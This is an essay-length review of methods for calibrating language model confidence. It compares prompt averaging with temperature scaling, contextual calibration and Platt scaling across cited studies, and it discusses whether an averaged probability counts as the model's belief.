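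The order mattered much less in Wu and Gales's results. For ensembles of LeNet, a small, old network design, they report an ECE of 11.6% without any temperature, 3.2% with temperatures applied before pooling and 2.2% with one applied afterwards. The 3.2% is probably so much lower than the 13.2% above because Rahaman and Thiery fitted separate temperatures to calibrate each network on its own, whereas Wu and Gales seem to have chosen theirs to suit the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery also tried fitting one shared temperature to suit the ensemble, and it worked about as well as pooling first. That temperature left each network slightly overconfident, which offset the underconfidence caused by averaging.

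A single network with a fitted temperature had the lowest ECE of the five options in the table, at 2.1%, and this is the result that most favours recalibration. The log loss is less favourable, since fitting the temperature lowered it only from 1.17 to 1.07, while plain averaging lowered it to 0.782. Most of averaging's advantage presumably comes from its 7.6 points of extra accuracy, which adjusting the temperature cannot provide. But the averaged networks were trained separately. When Kozodoi and colleagues had one language model vote over paraphrases, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, so averaging over prompts may have a much smaller advantage.

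### Correcting label bias with an empty input

Another low-compute correction needs no labelled data. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that language models are biased towards some answers regardless of the question, such as those that are common in the training text or appear near the end of the prompt. Lecture slides from Princeton University also list a bias towards whichever label occurs most often among the worked examples in the prompt. If a template for classifying reviews biases the model towards "positive", one can measure the bias by running the template without a review.

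Contextual calibration does this by putting a content-free text such as "N/A" where the review would go. Let $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ for that empty input. The corrected probability for a real input is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)/p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')/p_{\text{cf}}(y')}$$

Suppose a model assigns 0.70 to "positive" and 0.30 to "negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.60 and 0.40 when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.857 and 1.333, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes to "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was for "N/A". This correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds, while temperature scaling divides them by a constant. The two methods therefore correct different errors, and a model can still be overconfident after its label bias is removed.

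Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points for GPT-3 and GPT-2. Despite the method's name, these gains are in accuracy, not in calibration as defined here. The correction also made the best, average and worst prompts perform better and more alike, which is the result most relevant to prompt ensembles. *Calibrate Before Use* says this reduces the need for prompt engineering but doesn't eliminate it. If one extra run per template removes much of the difference between templates, an ensemble has less variance left to average away. However, the paper compared accuracy over whole datasets, so its results don't show how much the prompts' probabilities on individual questions converged.

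An input without content can be hard to find. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows the method failing on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model leaned towards "entailment", perhaps because "N/A" does follow from "N/A". A successor that fills the blanks with randomly chosen words failed on the same task. Batch calibration instead estimates the lean from the model's average output over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. Its weak point is the mix of inputs: if 90% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, the method will mistake part of that for bias. (Similar corrections exist for a model's preference for certain option positions.)

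### What one temperature cannot do

Unlike averaging over prompts, temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, but it doesn't need many. With 50 labelled images, Rahaman and Thiery cut an ensemble's ECE from 13.9% to 3.3% on average. The standard deviation across different sets of 50 was 1.9 points, so an unlucky choice of images could erase a good part of the gain. Reusing the training data for this didn't work.

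The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the model will face. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of multiple-choice datasets and used it on another group, where the best value was 1.13. At 1.35, a "yes" at 0.95 becomes 0.90, and at 1.13 it becomes 0.93. This overcorrection made the model underconfident where it had been overconfident. Even so, using 1.35 lowered ECE on the new datasets from 0.057 to 0.049. This is a single case from 2020 with a model of three billion parameters, so it shows that the problem exists but is weak evidence of how large it is for current models.

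Even with ideal labels, a temperature only rescales the probabilities from one prompt, so it doesn't change the order of the answers to a question. With more than two options, it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer, but only in close cases. For example, if one question has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.51, so the second question now has the more confident answer. Such swaps depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options, and they add no information about whether the answer is right.

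An ensemble does add new information. Suppose the first template gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on two questions. The other four templates also give 0.95 on the first question, but they give 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30 on the second. Any temperature applied to the first template alone gives both questions the same confidence, while averaging gives them 0.95 and 0.68. If the model is wrong more often on questions like the second, averaging improves discrimination, which a temperature on a single yes/no prompt cannot do.

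One can also combine the methods by averaging over the prompts first and then fitting a temperature to the result. Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature with paraphrased answers and retrieved background text. ECE fell from 0.049 with the temperature alone to 0.044 on one group of datasets, but rose from 0.075 to 0.079 on a harder set. For someone who has suitable labelled questions, flattening is therefore no reason to run five prompts. The extra runs are worthwhile only if they improve accuracy or the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

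## The case that an average hides the lack of a stable belief

Better accuracy or a better ranking would justify the extra runs, but neither would show that the averaged number is the model's own confidence. Suppose a model answers ten wordings of one yes/no question. In one case, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 under all ten. In another, it gives 0.99 under five wordings and 0.01 under the other five. The arithmetic average is 0.5 in both cases. Taking the geometric average of the odds also gives 0.5 in both, because log-odds of 4.6 and −4.6 cancel. Yet the model looks unsure only in the first case, since in the second it is nearly certain under every wording.

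The Brier score doesn't separate the two cases, since an average of 0.5 scores 0.25 in both. The decomposition even makes averaging look very effective in the split case, where the ten wordings have an average loss of 0.490 and averaging reduces the loss by 0.240, the variance between them. When all ten wordings give 0.5, averaging doesn't reduce the loss.

The cases do come apart when new evidence arrives. Suppose every prompt now includes a fact that is four times as likely if "yes" is right as if "no" is right, and the model updates by Bayes' rule under each wording. A probability of 0.5 rises to 0.80. In the split case, 0.99 rises to 0.997 and 0.01 to 0.039, so the arithmetic average only moves from 0.50 to 0.52. Anyone who took the original 0.5 for the model's degree of belief would have expected 0.80. (The geometric average does reach 0.80, so the arithmetic rule deserves part of the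 blame, but no single wording produces anything near 0.80.)

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies a test of this kind to nine open-weight models. It sets up beliefs in several ways, such as with a full record of past outcomes or a summary of them, and then adds the same new observations to each. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had about as much weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. Two states that lead to the same answer now can therefore respond differently to later evidence. The experiment varied how the models got their information rather than the wording of the question, so it supports the reasoning here but doesn't show that prompt ensembles have this problem.

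Good calibration doesn't show that the model has a degree of belief about any one question either, because calibration is a property of a set of questions. Suppose the average is 0.5 on each of 100 questions and "yes" is right on 50 of them, which is perfect calibration. "Yes" could still be right on 15 of the 50 questions where the wordings agree and on 35 of the 50 where they split, so the average would be off by 0.20 in each group. Even a perfect match in both groups wouldn't show a belief about any one question, since a coin, which has no beliefs, is calibrated in the same sense on questions where "yes" is right half the time.

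### Which wordings count

The average also depends on which prompts someone picks. The five templates in the running example average 0.68. Without the last two, the average is 0.90, and without the first two it is 0.52. If someone adds five trivial rewordings of the last template that also give 0.30, the average drops to 0.49 and the answer changes to "no". All of these templates may be good English with the same meaning, and nothing about the question or the model determines which of them belong in the pool or how many near-copies of one wording are too many. Averaging over option orders avoids this problem because one can run every order, but nobody can list every way to ask a question.

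One answer is to sample wordings from the questions that real users type. The average then estimates a definite quantity, the mean probability the model would give across those users. But doctors and their patients word medical questions differently, so one model could have two averages for the same claim. A company that serves only one of these groups may want exactly its own users' average. Still, it is strange to call that average a belief, because it changes with the audience while the model stays the same.

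Another answer is to test pools of prompts on labelled questions and keep the pool that scores best. This is a sensible way to get an accurate number, but it selects for truth, and the model's beliefs may be false. If a model has learned a common misconception, the best-scoring pool will be one whose wordings steer it away from that misconception, which makes the pool a worse measure of what the model believes.

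### What philosophers ask of a belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A credence attaches to a proposition, which is what a sentence claims, and different sentences can express the same proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Both questions are about the same proposition, so there should be one credence, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each.

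Keeling and Street look for a principle that would turn such token probabilities into a credence. The probability of "Yes" alone is not enough, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens also fails, even with the kind of rescaling that Jiang and colleagues used, because it leaves out words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Even a principle that included those words would have to start from some prompt, and Keeling and Street argue that choosing one of several equivalent prompts is arbitrary.

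The obvious way to avoid relying on one arbitrary wording is to combine the answers to many. In a footnote, Keeling and Street grant that a method based on the consistency of answers could plausibly deal with the problem, but add that it would need its own theoretical justification for why the result should reliably reflect the model's credence. The temperature users set when generating text is also an arbitrary choice, but for that they suggest the value used in training, typically 1, as a natural standard, and there is no comparable reason to treat any one wording as standard.

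They hold that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They think it at least plausible that such credences exist, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, current measurement methods may not track them, so the attributions could be generally false.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a representation inside a language model, such as a pattern of activations, must meet to count as belief-like.

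| Criterion | What the representation has to do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be reasonably accurate on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs |
| Coherence | Come close to obeying logic or the probability axioms, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects, so that one decoding method covers them all |
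| Use | Play the part of a belief in determining the model's output |

All four are matters of degree. Rewording falls under coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask how to interpret a model whose beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" differ greatly. But they don't think coherence is enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be coherent. Even perfect agreement across wordings therefore wouldn't prove that the model represents the truth.

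An averaged confidence may meet the accuracy criterion. It passes the rewording test automatically because it is computed from a fixed list of wordings, so we learn nothing about the model when it passes. It fails the use criterion because the model produces each answer from a single prompt, and a separate program computes the average afterwards. The average therefore at best measures something belief-like inside the model. Supporters of averaging can accept that, provided there is something inside to measure. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether there is, and they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, which is the only evidence an ensemble uses.

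*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states the coherence requirement mathematically. It treats a model's credences as a single probability distribution over possible states of the world and tests whether the observed confidence fits any such distribution. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30 for the same proposition can't both be the model's credence, but at least one of them could be a poor estimate of it. The paper itself distinguishes a model's confidence from the methods that estimate it.

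### A credence that single answers express badly

That distinction gives supporters of averaging their best reply. A credence may be a disposition to give answers near a certain value, and any one answer may express it with some error. Keeling and Street find this plausible in principle. If a model is asked for its confidence 100 times and mostly reports between 93% and 97%, one might infer that it is about 95% sure. A person's reports may scatter in the same way.

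Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a statistical model of this idea. They gave language models a set of cases, such as patients who might have chronic kidney disease, and put 16 prompts to the model about each one. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and the chance that prompt *j* leads to a "yes" decision depends on it:

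$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

Here logit means log-odds, $\alpha_j$ measures how much the prompt itself shifts answers towards "yes", and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the answers to it follow the belief. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, which worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weak ones. Weaker models, for instance, often needed a stronger belief before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, even when the payoffs were equivalent. Answers that look contradictory can therefore come from a single value of *z*, because each prompt shifts the answers differently.

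If this picture is right, though, the plain average is a poor way to recover the number, because it doesn't correct for any prompt's lean. Smolin and Wilder also have to set the scale of *z*, which they do by assuming that the model's stated probability equals *z* on average. This gives one prompt a special status, and Keeling and Street's worry about arbitrariness applies to that choice too.

The reply is also more convincing for some spreads than for others. Answers between 0.93 and 0.97 look like noise around a single credence, but answers of 0.99 and 0.01 don't look like noise around 0.5, because noise should sometimes produce an answer near the middle. In Smolin and Wilder's model, a belief of 0.5 makes a stated probability of 0.5 the most likely one, so that belief would fit such a split very badly. The running example lies in between. Its values could be scatter around a credence of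 about 0.75 or two clusters near 0.90 and 0.35, and five values are too few to tell which.

An average may also combine the beliefs of several believers. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, meaning a set of weights, from an instance, meaning the weights plus a particular text. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If beliefs belong to instances, then five templates create five believers, each of which may have a stable credence. None of them needs to hold the average, just as no member of a panel needs to hold the panel's mean opinion.

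### Averaging one person's guesses

People's answers shift with the wording too, and we still say that people have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue more generally that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent but are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. People also benefit from averaging, since the average of one person's repeated guesses at a quantity tends to be more accurate than a single guess (Vul and Pashler, 2008).

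In *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues extended this work to confidence. In three datasets, people answered questions twice and gave their confidence both times. The two judgments were strongly correlated, with medians between 0.5 and 0.85, but averaging them still worked better than taking the higher one, by 0.67 to 1.44 standard deviations. In simulations, averaging improved confidence judgments whether most people would get the question right or wrong, while taking the higher judgment did better than averaging only when people were right at least 60% of the time.

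Litvinova and colleagues suggest that such gains arise because people store varied and even conflicting information about a question and use only part of it each time they answer. This supports averaging over prompts, since different wordings might also draw on different parts of what a model has learned. But on this account, averaging helps because no single answer reflects everything the person knows, which doesn't require a stable credence.

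An older theory, from *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000), does treat each estimate as a stable underlying confidence plus random error. As one person repeats an estimate, the average converges, but not necessarily to the underlying confidence. For example, suppose that confidence is 0.95 and random error raises or lowers the log-odds by 2 with equal chance. The person then reports 0.99 or 0.72, and the average approaches 0.86. Ariely and colleagues therefore say that averaging one person's estimates is not mathematically guaranteed to improve calibration. But when the estimates come from different people with independent information, their theory predicts that the average gets better at separating true statements from false ones as more people are included.

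One model's answers to different prompts loosely resemble one person's repeated estimates. Asking someone the same question twice is more like resampling a model on one prompt than like varying the prompt. Litvinova and colleagues mention a closer match, in which researchers encourage people to approach a question from a different angle so that the errors in their estimates overlap less.

All this supports averaging as a way to get a better confidence estimate, but gives less reason to call the average the model's belief. Someone who is 60% sure of something on Monday and 90% sure three weeks later may do well to act on 75%, although they weren't 75% sure on either day.

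### Inaccurate or misdescribed

Critics of averaging may be claiming that the average is inaccurate, or that people are wrong to call it the model's own confidence. Researchers can test the first claim on questions with known answers. No score can settle the second, because a model could give well-calibrated numbers without believing them. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who write that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

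The second charge doesn't matter to many users. Someone who sends every answer with a confidence below 0.8 to a human checker needs the numbers to match how often the model is right, and doesn't have to know what it believes. Keeling and Street accept that calibrated numbers are sufficient for practical purposes like this, and Herrmann and Levinstein agree that reliable uncertainty figures can sometimes be enough to trust a system. For such a user, labeling the number "68%, averaged over these five templates" instead of "the model is 68% sure" solves the problem. A recalibrated number from a single prompt needs a label too, because when a temperature of 3.9 turns 0.95 into 0.68, the result is no more the model's own confidence than the average is. This charge therefore gives no reason to prefer recalibration to averaging.

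Whether a model has a stable belief matters to people who study honesty, because they compare what a model tells users with what it believes. Suppose a model answers "yes" without hedging, and its average confidence over ten wordings of the question is 0.5. If it gave 0.5 under all ten, the answer overstated its confidence. If it gave 0.99 under five wordings, including the user's, and 0.01 under the other five, the answer matched its confidence at that moment, and the fault is that its confidence changes with the wording. An evaluator who kept only the average couldn't distinguish these two cases.

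### Where the three views make different predictions

Researchers can test much of this disagreement without deciding what a belief is. If averaging works because errors caused by a prompt's wording cancel out, an average should still beat a typical single prompt after researchers fit a temperature to each. Fitting the temperatures should remove most of the average's advantage if the main problem is general overconfidence.

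The sceptical view can be tested by comparing answers to two sets of prompts. If the answers reflect a stable credence, two people who each independently write 20 good wordings of a question should get nearly the same average, and the answers to one set should help predict the answers to the other. A large difference between the averages, beyond what chance would produce, would count against a stable credence. The result may well depend on the model, since Xia and colleagues found that larger models' stated confidence varied less across prompts that asked for it in different ways.

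The most useful test in practice may be one that separates an average of 0.5 where the prompts agree from one where they disagree. Researchers often divide a model's total uncertainty into a part that every prompt shares and a part that comes from disagreement between prompts. If, among questions with the same average, the model is wrong equally often whether the prompts agree or disagree, a user who sees only the average loses little. If it is wrong more often when they disagree, the average omits a warning the user needed.

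## How much calibration improves when prompts are averaged

Averaging over prompts usually improves calibration a good deal compared with one uncorrected prompt. Much less of this advantage remains once the single prompt gets a fitted correction, such as a temperature. Whether any remains depends on which prompt one compares the average with, and on where the labelled questions come from. The simplest ensembles give every prompt the same weight. (Others learn the weights from labelled data, as in *Bayesian prompt ensembles*.)

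### Averaging compared with one uncorrected prompt

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested equal-weight averaging on seven open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models judged whether content was safe on two benchmarks, UnsafeBench, which consists of images, and HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs each image with a written query. They ran each input through 15 prompt templates that told the model to begin its reply with "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe. The templates differed in wording and in whether the model could add an explanation afterwards. The score was the probability of "U" as the first token, rescaled so that the probabilities of "U" and "S" summed to one.

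The individual templates were poorly calibrated. Under the template with the median log loss, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 was the most overconfident model. On UnsafeBench, 94.5% of its wrong answers under that template had confidence above 0.9.

The table gives averages over the seven models. Its first row is the mean result of the 15 templates when each is used alone. (ECE here compares the probability of "unsafe" with the share of inputs that really are unsafe.)

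| | UnsafeBench log loss | UnsafeBench ECE | HoliSafe-Bench log loss | HoliSafe-Bench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single template | 1.39 | 0.238 | 1.79 | 0.284 |
| Average of 15 templates | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.119 | 0.693 | 0.070 |

Averaging more than halved the log loss on both benchmarks. Some improvement over the mean template is mathematically guaranteed, but the average also beat the best of the 15 templates in log loss on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and in ECE on 10 of them. The best template is a demanding baseline because Weng and colleagues used the test labels to find it, which nobody could do in practice.

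The result is less impressive when compared with always giving a probability of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693 (last row of the table). On UnsafeBench, this would achieve 0.70 of the 0.77-point reduction in log loss that averaging achieved over a single template. On HoliSafe-Bench, always giving 0.5 did better than averaging. Most of the improvement from averaging therefore came from removing extreme probabilities on questions the models got wrong.

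The average has one clear advantage over the constant in that it can rank inputs. Its AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.5 for the constant. But the individual templates had a mean AUROC of 0.699, and the median template had 0.722, so using fifteen runs improved discrimination very little over the median template. This fits the view that averaging works mainly by reducing overconfidence.

The choice of averaging rule mattered a lot. Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining the probabilities without labels, and the arithmetic average had the lowest log loss on 12 of the 14 combinations. The geometric average came about tenth, which fits its sensitivity to very confident templates. The median did worst. If eight of the 15 templates give 0.99, the median is 0.99 whatever the other seven give, so it often keeps the overconfidence that the arithmetic average removes.

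Older experiments point in the same direction. Hua and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and found that averaging over reworded questions lowered ECE from 0.141 to 0.116 and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.27. In 2023, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, reported significant improvements for instruction-tuned models from a method called CAPE, which varies the template or the order of the options. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied paraphrased answers.)

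*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests averaging on a robot that acts only on the original command, so any improvement in calibration comes from the confidence alone. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rephrasings, and the averaged confidence had a lower ECE and log loss than the baseline on all three sets of tasks. This held when the researchers changed GPT-4o-mini's instructions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of rephrasings. Calibration also generally improved with more rephrasings.

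### Averaging compared with a corrected prompt

Beating an uncorrected prompt is a low bar when the model is badly overconfident, because almost anything that lowers its confidence will help.

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared temperature scaling with their method of summing over answer paraphrases, using up to five versions of each candidate answer. The table shows ECE for four models. Earlier training had already improved the calibration of all four, so the first column doesn't show their original ECE. UnifiedQA is a version of Google's T5 model trained to answer questions.

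| Model and questions | No further correction | Answer paraphrases | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, main test sets | 0.123 | 0.104 | 0.067 |
| BART, main test sets | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| UnifiedQA 3B, main test sets | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| UnifiedQA 11B, main test sets | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| UnifiedQA 3B, harder set | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.075 |
| UnifiedQA 11B, harder set | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.098 |

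Temperature scaling did better than paraphrasing with the three smaller models, by a wide margin where calibration was initially poor. On the harder set, for example, paraphrasing reduced the 3B model's ECE by 15% and temperature scaling reduced it by 48%. The 11B model was already well calibrated on the main test sets, and both methods made it very slightly worse there. On the harder set, paraphrasing came out ahead by 0.006 for the 11B model, but that could easily be chance, so the 11B results look more like a tie than a win for paraphrasing.

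Paraphrasing also didn't help with every kind of question. When the answer was a phrase taken from a passage, the 3B model's ECE stayed at 0.114, while adjusting the temperature lowered it to 0.107. On multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues found that the candidate answers whose confidence improved most came from shorter questions and had paraphrases with slightly more varied wording.

Hua's team averaged over rewordings of the question and also found that a temperature applied to the original prompt did better. The temperature gave an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.116 for averaging, and a lower Brier score on all nine question sets. The same seems to be true of CAPE. According to Weng and colleagues, the CAPE paper reports that individual prompts with a temperature tuned to the dataset can have a lower ECE than the CAPE ensemble without a tuned temperature.

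The strongest result for recalibration comes from the seven newer models. UnsafeBench has a training set of 8,109 labelled images, and Weng and colleagues used it to search for the best combination of a template and a correction. There were 15 templates and four options for each (no correction, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression), which makes 60 combinations. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

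$$\text{logit}(q) = a\,\text{logit}(p) + b$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of "unsafe" and $q$ is the corrected probability. Temperature scaling is the special case where $b$ is zero and $a$ is 1/*T*. Including $b$ lets Platt scaling correct a general lean towards "unsafe" or "safe" as well as overconfidence. Isotonic regression is even more flexible, since it can fit any curve that never falls as $p$ rises.

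On new UnsafeBench images, the chosen template with its correction had an average log loss of 0.546, compared with 0.624 for the uncorrected average of 15 templates. Its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.109. The single corrected template did better on 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark and needed a fifteenth as many runs.

The search picked Platt scaling for five models and isotonic regression for two, and never picked temperature scaling. At least for safety classifiers, a bias towards one label seems common enough that a single temperature isn't the best available correction. Studies that compare averaging only with temperature scaling may therefore make averaging look better than it would against the best single-prompt method.

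Weng and colleagues also applied batch calibration, which estimates the lean from unlabelled inputs, to one template they had drawn at random in advance. It improved that template's log loss on only nine of the 14 combinations and its ECE on only five. The plain average had lower log loss than the corrected template on all 14. Someone without labelled questions therefore has good reason to average, although with labels, a single run with a good correction would do better.

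Using labels to choose a prompt can also lead to a bad choice. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the template with the lowest uncorrected log loss on the training images gave the wrong answer 58.7% of the time, compared with 30.8% for a typical template. Its AUROC was 0.432, which is worse than guessing. Its log loss was lowest because only 28.9% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 70.6% for a typical template, and log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. The same template had the lowest log loss for Gemma 3, with an AUROC of 0.366. Choosing a prompt by log loss before correcting its confidence may therefore select the least confident prompt instead of the most informative one. Choosing the template and the correction together should reduce this problem, because a correction can lower the confidence of any template.

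### Averaging first and correcting afterwards

Hua and colleagues tested whether averaging still helps on top of a temperature, and reported all four combinations for their 900 questions.

| | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.141 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Averaging | 0.116 | 0.27 | 62% |
| Temperature | 0.090 | 0.22 | 64% |
| Averaging, then temperature | 0.039 | 0.21 | 62% |

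Judging by ECE, averaging and temperature scaling complement each other well. Averaging alone lowered ECE by 0.025 and temperature scaling alone by 0.051, but together they lowered it by 0.102. Hua's team plausibly suggest that this is because training on human feedback had pushed the model's probabilities close to 0 and 1, where temperature scaling works poorly. Averaging before scaling gives different probabilities to some questions that scaling alone would have to treat alike.

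Adding averaging to the temperature improved the Brier score much less, only from 0.22 to 0.21. Most of that improvement came from three sets on which the model was right about half the time. The score fell from 0.31 to 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, and from 0.30 to 0.26 on physics questions. Scores on the easier sets changed by at most 0.01. This fits the idea that averaging adds information when different wordings produce different answers, which probably happens more often on harder questions.

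The overall ECE of 0.039, calculated on the pooled questions, is also lower than the average of the nine sets' separate ECEs, 0.057. This is probably because the model was overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, and such errors can cancel when questions from different subjects share a bin. Hua's team describe the combined method as reducing ECE by over 70% across all the question sets, which is true of the pooled questions, but only two of the nine sets, OpenbookQA and nutrition, improved that much separately. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell by about half, from 0.235 to 0.122. On the marketing questions it ended where it started, at 0.037, while temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.024.

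More seriously, the paper doesn't say which questions it used to fit the temperature. If they were the same 900 questions, both results that use a temperature are too good. *Thermometer* (2024), which proposes another calibration method, calls it cheating to tune a temperature on labelled data from the test task, and uses the result only as a lower bound on the error. But reusing the questions would have helped both of Hua's temperature results, so it wouldn't by itself explain why averaging improved on the temperature alone.

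For the seven newer models, Weng and colleagues fitted a correction to the 15-template average the same way they did for the single templates. Everything in the next table except the uncorrected average uses labels from the UnsafeBench training set. The constant 0.403 is the share of training images that were unsafe.

| | Runs per input | UnsafeBench log loss | UnsafeBench ECE | HoliSafe-Bench log loss | HoliSafe-Bench ECE |
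|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, uncorrected | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Best template with its correction | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Average, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Always 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |

On UnsafeBench, the corrected single template had a lower log loss than the corrected average for all seven models. The differences were small, at most 0.027, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for six of the models. Only Gemma 3 showed a clear difference in ECE.

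This result and the earlier finding that averaging helps on top of temperature scaling come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. Hua's team compared the average with the question's original wording. Weng's team compared it with the best of 15 templates, chosen by a search that included the corrections. The average also included the other 14 templates, some of them poor. It may still be better than a typical template with its own correction, which would mean that some wording errors cancel. But someone with thousands of labelled examples has no reason to settle for a typical template, so the search is the fairer comparison in practice.

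### When the new questions differ from the labelled ones

The order reversed when Weng and colleagues applied the same scorers to HoliSafe-Bench without refitting them. The corrected average had the lower log loss on six of the seven models, with a mean of 0.651 compared with 0.680.

This is the best evidence that the extra runs can be worthwhile for someone who has labels, but it isn't overwhelming. The confidence interval excluded zero for four of the seven models. About half of the total advantage came from Gemma 3, whose log loss was 0.100 lower with the average. Without Gemma 3, the mean advantage falls from 0.029 to about 0.018. The ECE results are more consistent, with six of the seven confidence intervals favouring the average.

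Weng's team didn't test why the average transferred better. One likely reason is that a template that ranks first out of 15 on one benchmark does so partly because of features of that benchmark, such as the kinds of images in it, while an average depends less on any one template. This would also fit the earlier result on matched data, where the test images shared those features and gave the chosen template an advantage.

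Older evidence points the other way. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature on some datasets and applied it to new ones. It beat answer paraphrases by 0.002 on the datasets used for fitting, by 0.002 on the main test sets, and by 0.047 on the harder set. However, a temperature is a single number, so it is less likely to suit one dataset by accident. The newer experiment also used labels to choose the template, which makes the single prompt more likely to overfit.

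Neither method did well enough on HoliSafe-Bench for a user to trust its probabilities without further checks. The corrected single template was barely better than a constant prediction (0.680 compared with 0.685). The constant also had by far the lowest ECE, but only because the two benchmarks happen to contain similar shares of unsafe inputs. It can't distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones.

For a content filter, Weng and colleagues set each method's threshold so that at most 5% of the safe images in the training data would be flagged as unsafe. At those thresholds, the corrected average flagged 17.4% of the safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench, and the corrected single template flagged 19.5%. An operator using either threshold would block more than three times as much harmless content as intended.

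Real traffic may also contain far less unsafe content than a benchmark. Weng's team simulated this by giving more weight to the safe inputs, and compared the uncorrected average with the single uncorrected template that had the lowest training log loss. With the original mix, the average had clearly lower ECE on 12 of the 14 combinations and the single template on two. With only 5% of the content unsafe, the average had clearly lower ECE on ten and the template on four. The average's advantage in log loss was steadier and still clear on 12 of the 14.

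### Accuracy and the quality of paraphrases

Averaging can improve calibration while making the answers worse. Kamoda and colleagues saw this on questions built from 12,500 facts in the database Wikidata, 500 for each of 25 relations such as place of death. They added up the probabilities of identical answers across 30 prompts and used the winning answer's share of the total as its confidence.

In plots of confidence against accuracy, averaging over prompts brought all four sizes of T5 closer to perfect calibration. The two larger ones had been especially overconfident before averaging. But accuracy fell for four of the seven models in the study (T5-Large, T5-11B and both versions of FLAN-T5). Adding just one paraphrase caused a sudden drop in accuracy, and the effect stabilized only at around 20 prompts.

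Accuracy and calibration can diverge, as the question about Hans-Georg Gadamer's burial place shows. The ensemble replaced the right answer with "Erlangen, Germany", although the 30 prompts produced 18 different answers and only seven prompts gave that one. If every prompt had counted equally, its share would have been 7/30, or 0.23, and a wrong answer with such low confidence does little harm to calibration. Bad paraphrases make the answers more varied, which lowers confidence and makes an overconfident model look better calibrated even if the paraphrases add no useful information.

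Some of the scatter came from differences in wording. Kamoda's team counted only exact matches as identical, so it treated "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" as different answers. Combining different wordings of the same answer, as Jiang's team did, would have shown more accurately how much the answers varied across prompts. In this case, it would also have made the result worse by increasing Erlangen's lead.

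Paraphrasing also corrected some answers. When asked which continent Para District is on, T5-11B answered "Africa". Translating the question into French, Russian or German and back changed the answer to "South America", which is correct and became the combined answer.

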